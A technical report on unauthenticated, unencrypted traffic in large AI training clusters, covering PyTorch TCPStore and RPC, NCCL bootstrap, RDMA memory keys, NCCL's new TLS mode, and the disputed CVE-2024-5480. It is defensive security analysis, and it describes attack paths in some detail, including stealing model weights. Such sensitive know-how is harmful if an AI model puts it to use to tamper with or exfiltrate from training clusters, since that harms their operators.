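# Unauthenticated communication between machines in large-scale AI training clusters

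## How the machines in a training cluster communicate

Companies that build large AI models train them on clusters of thousands of processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed in servers on a fast private network. During training, the processors constantly exchange the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the gradients (which indicate how each weight should change), intermediate results, and the commands that synchronize the machines. By default, most of this traffic is unencrypted and has no cryptographic proof of who sent it. The software and hardware are designed as if every machine on the network belongs there. The safety of this design depends on who can get onto the network and what they could do from it, and any protection reduces speed.

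Machines in a training cluster communicate because the work is too large for any one of them. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 GB just to store them at two bytes each, and training often takes four to ten times that much memory, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how training generates network traffic. One GPU has tens of gigabytes of memory, or in some cases hundreds. Training even a mid-sized model on one GPU would also take years.

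Clusters have grown accordingly. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe the network and software Meta uses to run training jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that by November 2026 power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of that size beyond single data centers. The hardware is also replaced quickly. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, found that racks of NVIDIA's latest system were already running at four cloud providers in July.

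In this report, a node is one server, usually with several GPUs and several network cards. A rank is one numbered process in a training job, and it normally controls one GPU. The training fabric is the high-speed network between nodes.

### From launch to connection

A small training job might use two nodes with two GPUs each and run on PyTorch, a widely used open-source training framework. A user, or the cluster's scheduling software, runs PyTorch's launcher, torchrun, with the same command on both nodes. The command includes a job identifier and an endpoint, which consists of a machine's name and a port number (29400 by default). PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2026) describes the identifier as a user-defined name that each node uses to join the job. The launcher then starts one process per GPU. The four processes become ranks 0 to 3, with 0 and 1 on the first node and 2 and 3 on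 the second.

The torchrun manual also warns people who run several jobs on one machine to give each its own port, because otherwise two jobs might merge into one. The warning concerns accidents, but it suggests that a process at this stage needs to know only where to connect and which name to give in order to join a job.

The ranks now have to find each other, a step called rendezvous. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* says that each process finishes this step with its own rank, the total number of processes, and access to a shared key-value store. The store is a small server, reachable over ordinary TCP (the protocol behind most internet connections), where ranks post their addresses and read those of the others. Each process waits until all the others have joined.

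The processes next set up NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, which PyTorch recommends for all training on NVIDIA hardware. In NCCL's start-up phase, called the bootstrap, one process creates a "unique ID" that every other process needs before the group can form. According to NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator*, the ID can be sent by "any CPU communication system"; PyTorch uses the key-value store. Once it has the ID, each rank contacts rank 0 over TCP, learns who its neighbors are, and exchanges details about its GPUs and network cards. Another round of TCP handshakes then sets up the fast connections. *Environment Variables*, a reference page for AMD's counterpart to NCCL, briefly mentions these handshakes and a 64-bit "magic" value that they use.

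Start-up takes moments in a four-rank job, but it became a serious engineering problem at Meta's scale. Si and colleagues report that start-up with standard NCCL took more than four minutes on 96,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, the last rank waited 100 seconds to reach the bootstrap server. Beyond about 64,000 ranks, the queue of waiting connections overflowed and some connections silently failed. Their modified library made start-up up to eleven times faster, partly by moving the search for peers into PyTorch's store.

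Start-up also happens more than once. When a process fails, torchrun kills the surviving ones, forms a new group and restarts all the workers with new rank numbers. In elastic mode, it also admits nodes that arrive mid-job, stopping the workers and regrouping each time. Large jobs fail and restart often enough that Meta counted slow start-up as a real loss of training time. The TCP ports used for rendezvous and bootstrap are therefore needed throughout the job, and an attacker who missed the first start-up may be able to target a later one.

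### How RDMA moves the data

Once connected, the ranks send their bulk data by other routes. Inside a node, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, or over the server's internal PCIe bus if there is no NVLink. In rack-scale machines such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink connects GPUs across all the servers in a rack. Between nodes, the data crosses the training fabric, which is nearly always InfiniBand or RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). InfiniBand is a dedicated network with its own cards, cables and switches. RoCE carries the same style of transfer over Ethernet, and its current version wraps each message in the UDP and IP headers that ordinary network equipment uses.

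Both carry RDMA, remote direct memory access, and much of the security question turns on how RDMA works. With TCP, a program hands its data to the operating system, which copies it, cuts it into packets and passes them to the network card. The receiving machine does the reverse. At hundreds of gigabits per second this copying becomes a bottleneck. RDMA leaves the operating system out of the transfer, and a write from one machine to another goes roughly like this:

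1. The receiving program registers a region of its memory with its network card. The operating system takes part in this step. The program gets back a memory key (rkey), a number that a remote request must carry to touch that region.
2. Each program creates a queue pair, which is its endpoint of the connection: one queue for sending and one for receiving. A number identifies the queue pair, and the two sides exchange these numbers.
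3. The receiver tells the sender the address of the region and its memory key.
4. The sender puts a work request on its send queue, asking for certain bytes to go to that address under that key. Its card fetches the bytes from memory and transmits them.
5. The receiver's card writes the bytes straight into the named region.

The receiving processor does nothing in the last step. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale*, call such operations one-sided, meaning that a remote write or read needs no matching instruction on the other machine, although the program there must have arranged the memory, permissions and buffer lifetime beforehand. RDMA also has two-sided messages, for which the receiver must first post a buffer. Yang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RDMACell*, note that one-sided writes dominate the communication phase of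 large-scale AI training.

The operating system helps set up a connection but does not handle the transfers that follow, so a firewall or logging tool that hooks into its network software cannot inspect those transfers. They can often still be captured from the network itself. RoCE packets travel inside normal IP packets, so an engineer or intruder with access to the right point in the network can use standard tools.

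*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 2.19.1 of NCCL creates two RDMA queue pairs for every pair of ranks, one per direction. One carries the bulk data as a stream of remote writes, the last of which marks the data as complete for the receiver. The other carries a small "clear to send" message, also a remote write, that contains the receiving buffer's address and memory keys. Anyone who can read packets on the fabric can therefore read the keys that grant access to a rank's memory, unless the link is encrypted.

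GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, data leaving a GPU goes first to the server's main memory and from there to the network card. In the version that Hu and colleagues studied, NCCL uses GPUDirect RDMA only when the card and GPU are on the same PCIe switch. The buffer exposed to the network is then in GPU memory, and the data doesn't pass through the CPU or main memory.

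On a 200 Gb/s link, Huang and colleagues got 191 Gb/s through a single type of reliable RDMA connection. In a production system at ByteDance, RDMA cut the average time to fetch model parameters by 36% and total processor use by 11% compared with TCP. That system serves recommendation models, whose messages are far smaller than those of language-model training, so the percentages do not apply to language-model training. These gains explain why operators are reluctant to put software back into the path, although that would be the simplest place to add encryption.

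### All-reduce and all-gather on four ranks

The four-rank job can now take its first training step. Each rank holds a full copy of the model and receives its own batch of text. It runs the text through the model, compares the predictions with the real text, and works backward to compute a gradient for every weight. The four gradients differ because the batches differ. The ranks have to combine these gradients before they change any weights.

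The operation for this is all-reduce, which adds up a value from every rank and gives every rank the result. An operation in which all ranks take part is called a collective. In a crude all-reduce, each rank sends its whole gradient to each of the other three. NCCL has several better methods, and for large transfers it commonly arranges the ranks in a ring, where each sends only to the next.

Each rank cuts its gradient into four chunks, A to D. For simplicity, suppose chunk A is a single number, with starting values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on ranks 0 to 3. The sum should be 10.

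| Transfer | Chunk A | Value of A sent | Chunk B | Chunk C | Chunk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 0 |
| 2 | 1 → 2 | 3 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | 6 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| 4 | 3 → 0 | 10 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| 5 | 0 → 1 | 10 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 0 |
| 6 | 1 → 2 | 10 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

In the first transfer, rank 0 sends its value, 1, to rank 1, which adds its own value, 2. Rank 1 then sends 3 to rank 2, which adds 3. Rank 2 sends 6 to rank 3, which adds 4 to get the finished sum, 10. The ranks add up the other chunks in the same way, starting each chunk at a different rank, so after three transfers each rank has one finished chunk. Engineers call this first half of the process reduce-scatter. In the remaining three transfers, the finished chunks go round the ring unchanged until every rank has all four.

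The second half is an all-gather, the other collective that matters most here. Each rank starts with one piece and ends with every piece. With four ranks, this takes three transfers, which copy the data without doing any arithmetic on it.

In the ring, each rank sends 2 × (p − 1)/p × M for a gradient of size M on p ranks. With four ranks, this is 1.5M, compared with 3M for the crude method. As p grows, the amount approaches 2M. The number of sequential transfers also grows with the ring, so for small messages NCCL may use a tree, which needs fewer rounds. NCCL can also use NVIDIA's SHARP technology, in which the network switches sum the values and therefore must be able to read them.

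In the example, ranks 0 and 1 share a node, as do ranks 2 and 3, so only the hops from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 0 cross the training fabric. Someone listening on those two links would see raw chunks from single ranks in the first transfer, partial sums in the next two, and, by the end, all four finished sums. A receiving rank has no second copy of the number it receives. If rank 1's 3 were changed to 30 on the way to rank 2, rank 2 would add its own 3 and pass on 33.

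After the all-reduce, each rank applies the same update to its own copy of the weights, and the loop starts again.

### What crosses the network in larger jobs

The example used data parallelism, in which every rank has the whole model and works on different data. This stops working when the model no longer fits on one GPU, so engineers split the model across several. How they split it determines what an observer could find in the network traffic. Avesani and colleagues calculated the sizes below for a small model like GPT-2, with 128 million weights and batches of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). "Activations" are the intermediate results that one layer of the model passes to the next.

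| Kind of parallelism | What each rank holds | What the ranks exchange | How often | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | Gradients | Once per weight update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | A few consecutive layers | Activations forward, their gradients back | Once each way per batch, between neighbors | 50 MB each way |
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Activations and their gradients | Four all-reduces per layer per batch | 50 MB each |
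| Fully sharded | A piece of the weights, gradients and optimizer state | Weights and gradients | Two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter per step | About 1.5 times the traffic of data parallelism |

Optimizer state is the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight.

The last row matters most for secrecy. In plain data parallelism, the weights don't need to be sent at each step, since every rank computes the same update from the same summed gradient. In fully sharded training, no rank has a complete copy, so the ranks gather the weights over the network before the forward pass and again before the backward pass. A full copy of the current model therefore crosses the network in pieces twice per step for the whole run. Sharding only the optimizer state and gradients keeps the traffic close to that of data parallelism.

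Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to only some of the model's sub-networks, or "experts". The experts sit on different GPUs, so the ranks must also exchange token representations in an all-to-all operation, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the same small example, spread over eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 44 MB in each of these phases. This traffic pattern depends on the text, which determines which experts each token goes to.

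Real training jobs combine several kinds of parallelism. Tensor parallelism needs an exchange every few milliseconds, so engineers usually keep it on NVLink inside a node, where someone monitoring the network between nodes would not see it. Pipeline and data parallelism tolerate slower links and run between nodes. The amount of data sent grows with the model. For a model with 100 billion weights, the gradients take up 200 GB at two bytes each. By the ring formula, each complete copy of the model then sends close to 400 GB per update when there are many copies.

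The traffic is also regular. At each training step, a few large flows briefly fill the links, then stop while the GPUs compute. GPUs sit idle when they have to wait for data. On a modest test cluster with 10 Gb/s links, Avesani and colleagues found that the share of each step spent on all-reduce rose from 15% with two GPUs to about 24% with seven. Production clusters have far faster links and hide much of the communication behind computation, so those percentages are a poor guide to them. But the share generally rises as GPUs are added, which is why people object to even a small added delay on every transfer.

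### The separate networks

A training node is normally connected to more than one network. The training fabric, or backend network, carries the exchanges between ranks. All other traffic uses the frontend, which consists of three networks. The storage network carries training data to the node and checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, away from it. Administrators use the management network to configure, monitor and restart machines. Users log in and submit jobs over the third network, the only one that most people in the organization use. Some operators give each network its own cables and switches, while others run several networks on shared equipment and separate them through configuration.

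This separation is the main reason the lack of encryption on the fabric has seemed acceptable. If only training nodes connect to the fabric, an outsider cannot send packets to it. However, every node is also attached to at least one other network, so an attacker who takes over a node can use it to reach the fabric. The TCP part of start-up also does not have to run on the fabric. PyTorch and NCCL try to pick a suitable network interface automatically. AMD describes a default, which the operator can override, that prefers interfaces whose names begin with "ib", for InfiniBand. Depending on these settings, rendezvous and bootstrap may run on the same network as logins or storage.

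The fabric has also become physically large. In Meta's design, as Si and colleagues describe it, three layers of switches connect the GPUs within a building, and a mesh of links joins the top layers of neighboring buildings into one RoCE fabric. Data sent between buildings passes through about six switches and a cable that leaves the building, and it takes about 30 times as long to arrive as data sent within a rack. Clusters that span regions, like those Shilov reported on, extend the fabric even farther beyond any single locked room.

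### Four kinds of protection

People often call a network "secure" without saying in which respect. Four properties need separating.

Authentication lets a machine verify the identity of the machine it is communicating with. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. Integrity protection lets the receiver detect any change made to the data in transit. An ordinary checksum catches random errors but doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the data can compute a new checksum. Segmentation divides a network so that machines can reach only those they need.

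Each can exist without the others. In the earlier example, rank 1 sends the number 3 to rank 2 across the training fabric.

- With authentication alone, the two ranks prove who they are when they connect, perhaps with a pre-shared key, a secret given to all members of the job in advance. They then send plain data. A compromised switch can read the 3 and turn it into a 30.
- With encryption alone, the switch sees only noise. Under some ciphers, however, flipping a bit of the noise flips the same bit of the decrypted number, and rank 2 has no means of noticing. If the ranks never checked identities, rank 2 may also be holding a perfectly private conversation with an impostor.
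- With integrity protection alone, the ranks agree on a fresh key without identifying themselves and attach to each message a tag computed with that key. Rank 2 will now reject the 30. Anyone on the path can still read the 3, and rank 2 still cannot tell whether the process that it agreed the key with was really rank 1.
- With segmentation alone, machines outside the job's part of the network cannot reach either rank. The 3 travels in the open, the switch can change it, and any machine inside the same segment can pose as rank 1.

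Products usually bundle several of these. For example, modern encryption protocols almost always include integrity protection. But calling a fabric "isolated" means only that it is segmented, and encrypting the cables between a cloud provider's buildings does not give rank 2 a way to identify rank 1.

### Four positions for an attacker

What an attacker can do depends mostly on where they are.

A local user has an ordinary account on a training node, without administrator rights. An attacker can get this access by stealing a password or login key, and a malicious colleague on a shared cluster already has it. A malicious dependency can provide similar access, because training code imports dozens of outside software packages and a tampered one runs with all the permissions of the job that loaded it. With either kind of access, the attacker can open TCP connections to other nodes. They may also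 be able to issue RDMA requests, within the limits that the network card and its driver enforce, because RDMA is designed to give ordinary programs direct use of the card.

A remote administrator fully controls a machine on the fabric other than the victim's. A co-tenant (another customer of the same cloud) starts in this position if the provider rents whole servers and fails to separate its customers on the fabric. A local user reaches it by exploiting a flaw that grants administrator rights on their own node. Unlike an ordinary user, a remote administrator controls the machine's network software and card settings, and so can send packets that normal software would not produce. The effect of these packets depends on how the receiving card checks them.

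An in-path attacker controls a switch or cable that the traffic passes through. The attacker could gain this position by stealing credentials for a switch's management interface, exploiting a flaw in its firmware, tampering with it before delivery, or tapping a fiber between buildings. This is probably the hardest of the four positions to obtain, and the most powerful against unprotected traffic, because the attacker can read, drop, delay or alter traffic without guessing any of the numbers that identify a connection.

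A control-port attacker can reach only the job's TCP ports, which are used for rendezvous, bootstrap and similar coordination. They cannot see bulk data or send RDMA traffic. The attacker needs only one network that is less separate than its owners believe, and might work from a login server, a monitoring system, or an office laptop that a carelessly written firewall rule lets through.

Attackers can also move between positions. For example, a control-port attacker who manages to run their own program on a training node (remote code execution) becomes a local user there, or an administrator if the training job runs with administrator rights.

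## What the communication software says it trusts

NVIDIA and the PyTorch project both state in their documentation that their communication software does not encrypt traffic by default and needs a trusted network. The documentation is good evidence of how the developers meant people to use the software and how it behaves with default settings, but poor evidence of how any particular company runs its cluster. An operator may have left the defaults unchanged, added firewalls or encrypted links, or used a private version of the library, as Meta does for its largest jobs.

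### NCCL's unique ID and magic value

An application that uses NCCL has to start the processes and send NCCL's unique ID from one process to the others. NVIDIA's *Setup*, a chapter of the NCCL user guide, contrasts NCCL with MPI, an older standard for parallel programs that also covers launching and managing the processes.

RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, uses the same steps, which AMD's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions* describes. Each new communicator, a group of ranks that will exchange data, has its own ID. Every process in the group calls the library with that ID, the total number of ranks, and its own rank number. Nothing in the procedure ties a rank number to a particular machine or user. Recent versions can also add ranks to an existing group. One existing rank creates a new ID, and each new rank again supplies its own number. An outsider could not start this process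 alone, because all the existing ranks must make the same call.

A process cannot join without the ID, so the ID works a little like a password. But PyTorch passes it through the key-value store, which sends everything unencrypted and accepts any client that can connect.

The magic value is a separate check. AMD describes it as a 64-bit number that NCCL uses when it opens TCP connections for its Socket transport, which carries bulk data when there is no RDMA, and for setting up InfiniBand connections between ranks. The default for these connections is a constant built into the library, so unrelated jobs use the same number unless somebody changes it. Bootstrap connections use a different magic value for each communicator.

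AMD suggests setting the magic value to the job number assigned by Slurm, a widely used cluster scheduler, to "reduce accidental cross-talk" between jobs that share nodes and ports. Suppose a rank in one job restarts and connects to a port that another job has just taken over. A mismatch between the two jobs' magic values exposes the mistake, but if the values are the same, the second job may treat the stray process as one of its own.

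But an attacker can choose which number to send. The built-in default is in NCCL's published source code. Slurm assigns job numbers in sequence as small integers, and other users of the cluster can normally see them in the queue. A random 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, so guessing it is impractical, but on an unencrypted connection anyone who records the handshake can read the number and reuse it. The software checks the number only while the connection is being opened, so an in-path attacker can let the handshake through and alter everything that follows.

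To authenticate each other, the two sides would have to prove that they know a secret without sending it. For example, rank 1 could send rank 2 a fresh random number, and rank 2 could reply with a result computed from that number and a shared secret. Rank 1 would do the same computation and compare the results. An eavesdropper who recorded both messages could not reuse them for the next connection, which would use a different random number. The magic value involves no such computation.

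### NVIDIA's position and the optional TLS mode

NVIDIA states that NCCL "does not encrypt network communication" by default and that the user is responsible for running it over a secure network. This applies to both the bootstrap and the high-speed transfers. In a large organization, the user who starts a training job may have little control over the network. A researcher can choose the bootstrap's network interface with an environment variable, but another team usually manages the switches and firewalls.

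By October 2026 NVIDIA had documented an optional way to encrypt part of the traffic. It uses TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, with a pre-shared key. Setting it up and using it involves four steps:

1. Whoever compiles NCCL selects OpenSSL 3, a standard encryption library. Without this choice, the compiled library has no TLS support.
2. The application obtains a random key for the job, at least 32 bytes long, and delivers it to every process. NVIDIA leaves the method of delivery to the application.
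3. Every process gives the key to NCCL through a new function, ncclSetEncryption, before it creates a unique ID or starts any NCCL networking.
4. Whenever two processes open a TCP connection through NCCL, they use the key to authenticate the handshake and derive fresh encryption keys for that connection.

If a process requests encryption and NCCL cannot provide it, because the build lacks TLS support or the key is invalid, NCCL sensibly returns an error instead of continuing without encryption. By contrast, according to AMD, a malformed setting for the magic value produces a warning and a return to the built-in default, which other jobs also use.

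All processes in a job share one key, so a successful handshake shows only that the other process has that key, not which rank it is. An attacker who steals the key from any one node could pose as any rank, and in a job with 100,000 ranks the key is in the memory of 100,000 processes. NVIDIA also says applications should keep the same key until the job ends, since changing it while connections are active can prevent processes from reconnecting. An operator could presumably issue a new key each time the whole job restarts.

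NVIDIA does not specify whether someone who steals the job's key could use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. In TLS 1.3, they could if the connection relies on the pre-shared key alone, but not if it combines that key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which the two sides compute a temporary secret that neither transmits.

### What the TLS mode leaves out

The TLS mode covers TCP connections that NCCL itself opens, including those for the bootstrap, later coordination between ranks, and the Socket transport. It also covers NCCL's other services that use the same socket code, so it still matters after start-up. One of these is RAS, a monitoring system added in version 2.24 to help diagnose crashes and hangs. According to NVIDIA, each process runs a monitoring thread, and these threads form their own TCP network to check each other's health.

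The mode does not cover InfiniBand or other RDMA traffic, NVLink, memory shared between processes on one node, or plugins that bring their own network code. In the four-rank example from the previous section, rank 1 sends a partial sum of 3 to rank 2 on the other node. If the nodes have only ordinary Ethernet and NCCL uses its Socket transport, TLS protects the sum, and a compromised switch can neither read it nor change it unnoticed. If the nodes use RoCE, TLS protects only the bootstrap, and the sum crosses the network unencrypted.

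NCCL sends the memory keys over the fabric by RDMA, so encrypting the TCP part of start-up doesn't hide them from someone who can read the fabric later.

Large training clusters nearly always use InfiniBand or RoCE, so in the biggest jobs the TLS mode protects a tiny share of the bytes. It still helps against an attacker who can reach a control port, because the attacker would need the key to get past NCCL's handshake. But the same attacker could try PyTorch's own ports, which NCCL's encryption does not protect. NVIDIA makes applications responsible for securing the process launcher, the exchange of unique IDs and the distribution of the key. An application that delivered the key through PyTorch's key-value store would expose it to anyone who could read the store.

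A performance setting can also reduce what the encryption covers. AMD's reference describes an option, available since version 2.23, that moves an exchange between ranks during start-up from the usual TCP sockets to NCCL's high-speed network. If that network is InfiniBand, the exchange falls outside what NVIDIA says its encryption covers. An operator who turned on both this option and TLS might wrongly believe that TLS protected the whole bootstrap.

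### When NVIDIA introduced the TLS mode

NCCL 2.32 is almost certainly the first release with the TLS mode. *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, NVIDIA's notes for the August 2026 release, lists many new features but no encryption. The contents page of NVIDIA's user guide for version 2.32 lists instructions for building with TLS and configuring it, as well as the function ncclSetEncryption. That function is also in *NCCL API*, NVIDIA's current list of NCCL functions, but not in an earlier list.

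The feature was therefore very new in late 2026. Jobs using version 2.31 or earlier had no built-in encryption, and jobs using 2.32 had it only if whoever compiled the library had chosen to include it.

### PyTorch's security policy

PyTorch's developers describe the risk more explicitly than NVIDIA does. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in version 2.6.0, describes the distributed features as intended for internal communication only and not built for untrusted networks. It names three components: c10d, the layer that provides collectives such as all-reduce and passes them to NCCL or another library; RPC (remote procedure call), which lets one process run a function on another; and TCPStore, the key-value store that ranks use at start-up.

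According to the policy, these components have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted, "for performance reasons". They also "accept connections from anywhere, and execute the workload sent without performing any checks". The policy states that anyone with network access can therefore run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. The developers do not consider this, or anything else in the policy's section on secure use, a vulnerability. A reply in the forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan* suggested that this policy might explain the rejection of CVE-2024-5480, a vulnerability report about RPC.

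The warning applies most directly to RPC. PyTorch's *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019) explains that a caller names a destination worker, a function and its arguments, and the worker runs the function and returns the result. The feature is designed to run what other machines request, and without authentication the worker cannot reliably tell a legitimate request from an intruder's.

The risk with c10d depends on what the program sends. An ordinary all-reduce moves arrays of numbers, so a false message would corrupt values but would not normally run as code. But c10d's functions for sending Python objects between ranks use pickle, Python's built-in method for turning objects into bytes and back. PyTorch warns that malicious pickle data can run arbitrary code when the receiver unpacks it, and tells programmers to use these functions only with data they trust. In practice, using them means trusting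 every machine that can pose as a rank.

TCPStore holds values for clients to read back, so the danger depends on what programs do with those values. The policy's sentence about executing the workload is probably too broad for TCPStore, but TCPStore still has no authorization or encryption.

The performance argument makes sense for bulk transfers but seems weaker for TCPStore. Its messages are small and mostly concern coordination, although tens of thousands of ranks may contact the store at once. The policy gives no measurements for any of the three components.

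PyTorch had reached version 2.14 by 2026, and its position seems to have stayed the same since version 2.6.0, though the evidence is indirect. The documentation of vLLM, open-source software for running trained models, repeats the policy's main points, which are that PyTorch's communication features are for internal use only, have no authorization or encryption, and accept connections from anywhere. It refers readers to PyTorch for the details. PyTorch also describes its RPC interfaces as stable and in maintenance mode, so they seem unlikely to gain a new security layer.

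vLLM's advice shows where this leaves the operator. It recommends a dedicated, isolated network, segmentation, and firewall rules that open only the necessary ports. NVIDIA and PyTorch also leave this protection to the network. None of their software can check whether anyone has actually provided it.

### What TCPStore holds and where it listens

Wu explains in *Introduction to Libuv TCPStore Backend* that PyTorch creates a TCPStore whenever a program sets up a group of processes without supplying its own store. Usually, the process with rank 0 runs the server and all the ranks connect to it.

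Besides the ranks' addresses and NCCL's unique ID, the store can hold counters that synchronize the ranks. Wu describes a test of a barrier that uses such a counter to hold every rank until all have arrived. Each rank adds one to the counter, and the rank that brings it to the expected total writes another entry. The waiting ranks continue when they see that entry. The counter doesn't record who made each addition, so in a four-rank job, a stray client that added one would release the group while one rank was still missing.

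PyTorch's developers have since rebuilt the server, mainly to handle very large jobs, and the new version has been the default since PyTorch 2.4. Wu tested it with 1,024 to 98,304 ranks. At the largest size, it started in 100 seconds, while the old version timed out after more than 30 minutes. Wu says the change was meant to improve scalability and robustness, and does not mention authentication.

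The store is also easier to reach than its settings suggest. Someone starting a job normally gives PyTorch an address for rank 0's node, but this address only tells clients where to connect. TCPStore listens on all of the machine's network interfaces whatever address the user provides, according to an advisory from vLLM's developers reproduced by Miggo, a security company. The vLLM developers reported this privately to PyTorch's developers, who replied that the behavior was intentional. The vLLM developers then changed vLLM so that the store would listen only on a chosen private interface.

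Suppose rank 0's node has one address on the training fabric and others on the storage, management and user networks. The operator gives PyTorch the fabric address, and all the ranks connect over the fabric. The store's port is also open on the other three networks, unless a firewall blocks it. A control-port attacker on a login server could therefore reach the store without access to the fabric. NCCL's setting for which interfaces it uses does not control where PyTorch's store listens.

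One way to avoid the store is to have PyTorch coordinate start-up through a file on shared storage. Access then depends on the file's permissions and the security of the storage network. NCCL still has to make its own connections afterwards.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers another alternative in HyperPod, its managed training service. *Collective communication initialization improvements*, from AWS, describes modified versions of NCCL, Gloo and PyTorch that start without a TCPStore or a central root process. AWS presents this as a way to recover faster from failures and to remove a single point of failure. The change also removes a service that an attacker could contact, but AWS does not describe how the processes authenticate each other.

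### Gloo, RCCL and network plugins

PyTorch recommends Gloo for training on ordinary processors and as the fallback when NCCL causes trouble. A single job can use Gloo for data in main memory and NCCL for data on the GPUs, so a GPU training job may also have Gloo connections open. Gloo is part of PyTorch's distributed package, so it comes under the same security policy. Its source code includes a TCP transport that uses TLS and certificates, but this works only in copies compiled with OpenSSL support. Certificates can in principle identify individual machines, unlike a single key for the whole job.

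RCCL closely follows NCCL's functions and settings, including the magic value. According to AMD's *RCCL environment variables*, RCCL's bootstrap can also run over ordinary sockets. AMD's list of functions does not include ncclSetEncryption, even though its list of settings already covers several changes from version 2.32, so RCCL has no documented equivalent of NVIDIA's TLS mode. This may be a delay, since AMD adopts many NCCL features after NVIDIA releases them.

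Both libraries do have a setting that affects isolation on InfiniBand. A partition key is a label that determines which ports may communicate with each other, and the fabric's central controller, called the subnet manager, gives each port a table of the keys it may use. By default, the library uses the first key in the table. Since version 2.31, a user can request a particular key by value, and the connection fails if the port does not have it. How well this isolates ports depends on how the administrator assigned the keys. If every port has the same first key, the default setting provides no isolation.

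Cloud providers often supply their own network plugins, which replace NCCL's built-in network code. Google Cloud, for example, distributes a plugin called gIB, either alone or with a compiled copy of NCCL. The gIB package can write settings to the system-wide NCCL configuration file. NCCL's TLS mode doesn't cover plugins that provide their own transport, so a customer would need to ask the provider how the plugin protects its traffic.

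A customer might not realize that a plugin is in use, because if nobody specifies one, the library loads any plugin it finds under a standard file name. Both conditions for NCCL's encryption, a build with TLS support and traffic that stays on NCCL's own sockets, may therefore depend on the provider's choices.

According to replies in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Blackwell GPUs have circuits that can encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The feature is part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's work from the owner of the machine. A user in the thread reported that systems with eight B200 GPUs, a Blackwell model, worked in confidential computing mode after a driver update. The previous generation, Hopper, does not encrypt NVLink traffic in its comparable multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe.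 NVLink encryption would not protect data that leaves the rack over InfiniBand or RoCE.

### Defaults at each layer

The table covers the software as its developers ship it. "None" under authentication means no cryptographic check of who is connecting.

| Layer | Default authentication | Default encryption | Available option |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch TCPStore | None | None | No built-in protection; start-up through a shared file avoids the store |
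| PyTorch RPC | None | None | No built-in protection; the policy requires a trusted network |
| Gloo over TCP | None | None | TLS with certificates, if compiled in |
| NCCL bootstrap and coordination over TCP | None; a magic value separates jobs | None | TLS 1.3 with one key per job, almost certainly from version 2.32 |
| NCCL Socket transport | None; a magic value separates jobs | None | The same TLS mode |
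| NCCL over InfiniBand or RoCE | None; the hardware checks connection numbers and memory keys | None | None in NCCL; protection has to come from the network |
| NVLink | None in NCCL | None in NCCL | Hardware encryption on Blackwell GPUs in confidential-computing mode |
| RCCL | None; a magic value separates jobs | None | No encryption function in AMD's list |
| Cloud network plugins | Depends on the plugin | Depends on the plugin | Outside NCCL's TLS mode if the plugin has its own transport |

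## Vulnerability reports and the dispute over PyTorch's remote calls

Since 2024, security researchers have filed several vulnerability reports about the ability of a machine on the network to run its own code on a PyTorch training node. PyTorch's security policy describes this behavior, and PyTorch's developers consider it intended. The outcome of the dispute affects which warnings reach the people who run clusters.

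The reports went into the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system, a public catalogue of numbered security flaws. Only certain organizations may issue numbers, and the issuer can later withdraw an entry by marking it rejected. Many companies run scanning tools that check their installed software against the catalogue. Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that could do. The score doesn't measure how many systems expose the flaw to attackers or how many attacks have occurred.

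### How a remote call gives the sender control

CVE-2024-5480 concerns torch.distributed.rpc, the part of PyTorch that lets one worker run functions on another. Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft* quotes an explanation from huntr, a platform that pays researchers to find flaws in AI software. A worker packs a function and its data into an object called a PythonUDF (for "user-defined function") and sends it to the master, the node that starts the job. The master unpacks it and runs the function.

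Suppose a programmer writes a function that adds two arrays and expects the workers to call only that function. PyTorch does not enforce this restriction. A worker can instead ask the master to call eval, a built-in Python function that runs text as code, and supply any text. The master runs that code with the permissions of whoever started the job, which usually include access to the training data, the model weights and any login credentials stored in the same account.

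Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution in Distributed RPC Framework* (2024) recommends an allow-list, so that workers can call only known, safe functions. This would stop requests for eval, but probably wouldn't be enough, because the PythonUDF arrives as a pickle, and a malicious pickle can run code while the master is unpacking it, before any check on the function's name. A full fix would need either a safer message format as well as the allow-list, or authentication that keeps strangers from sending anything.

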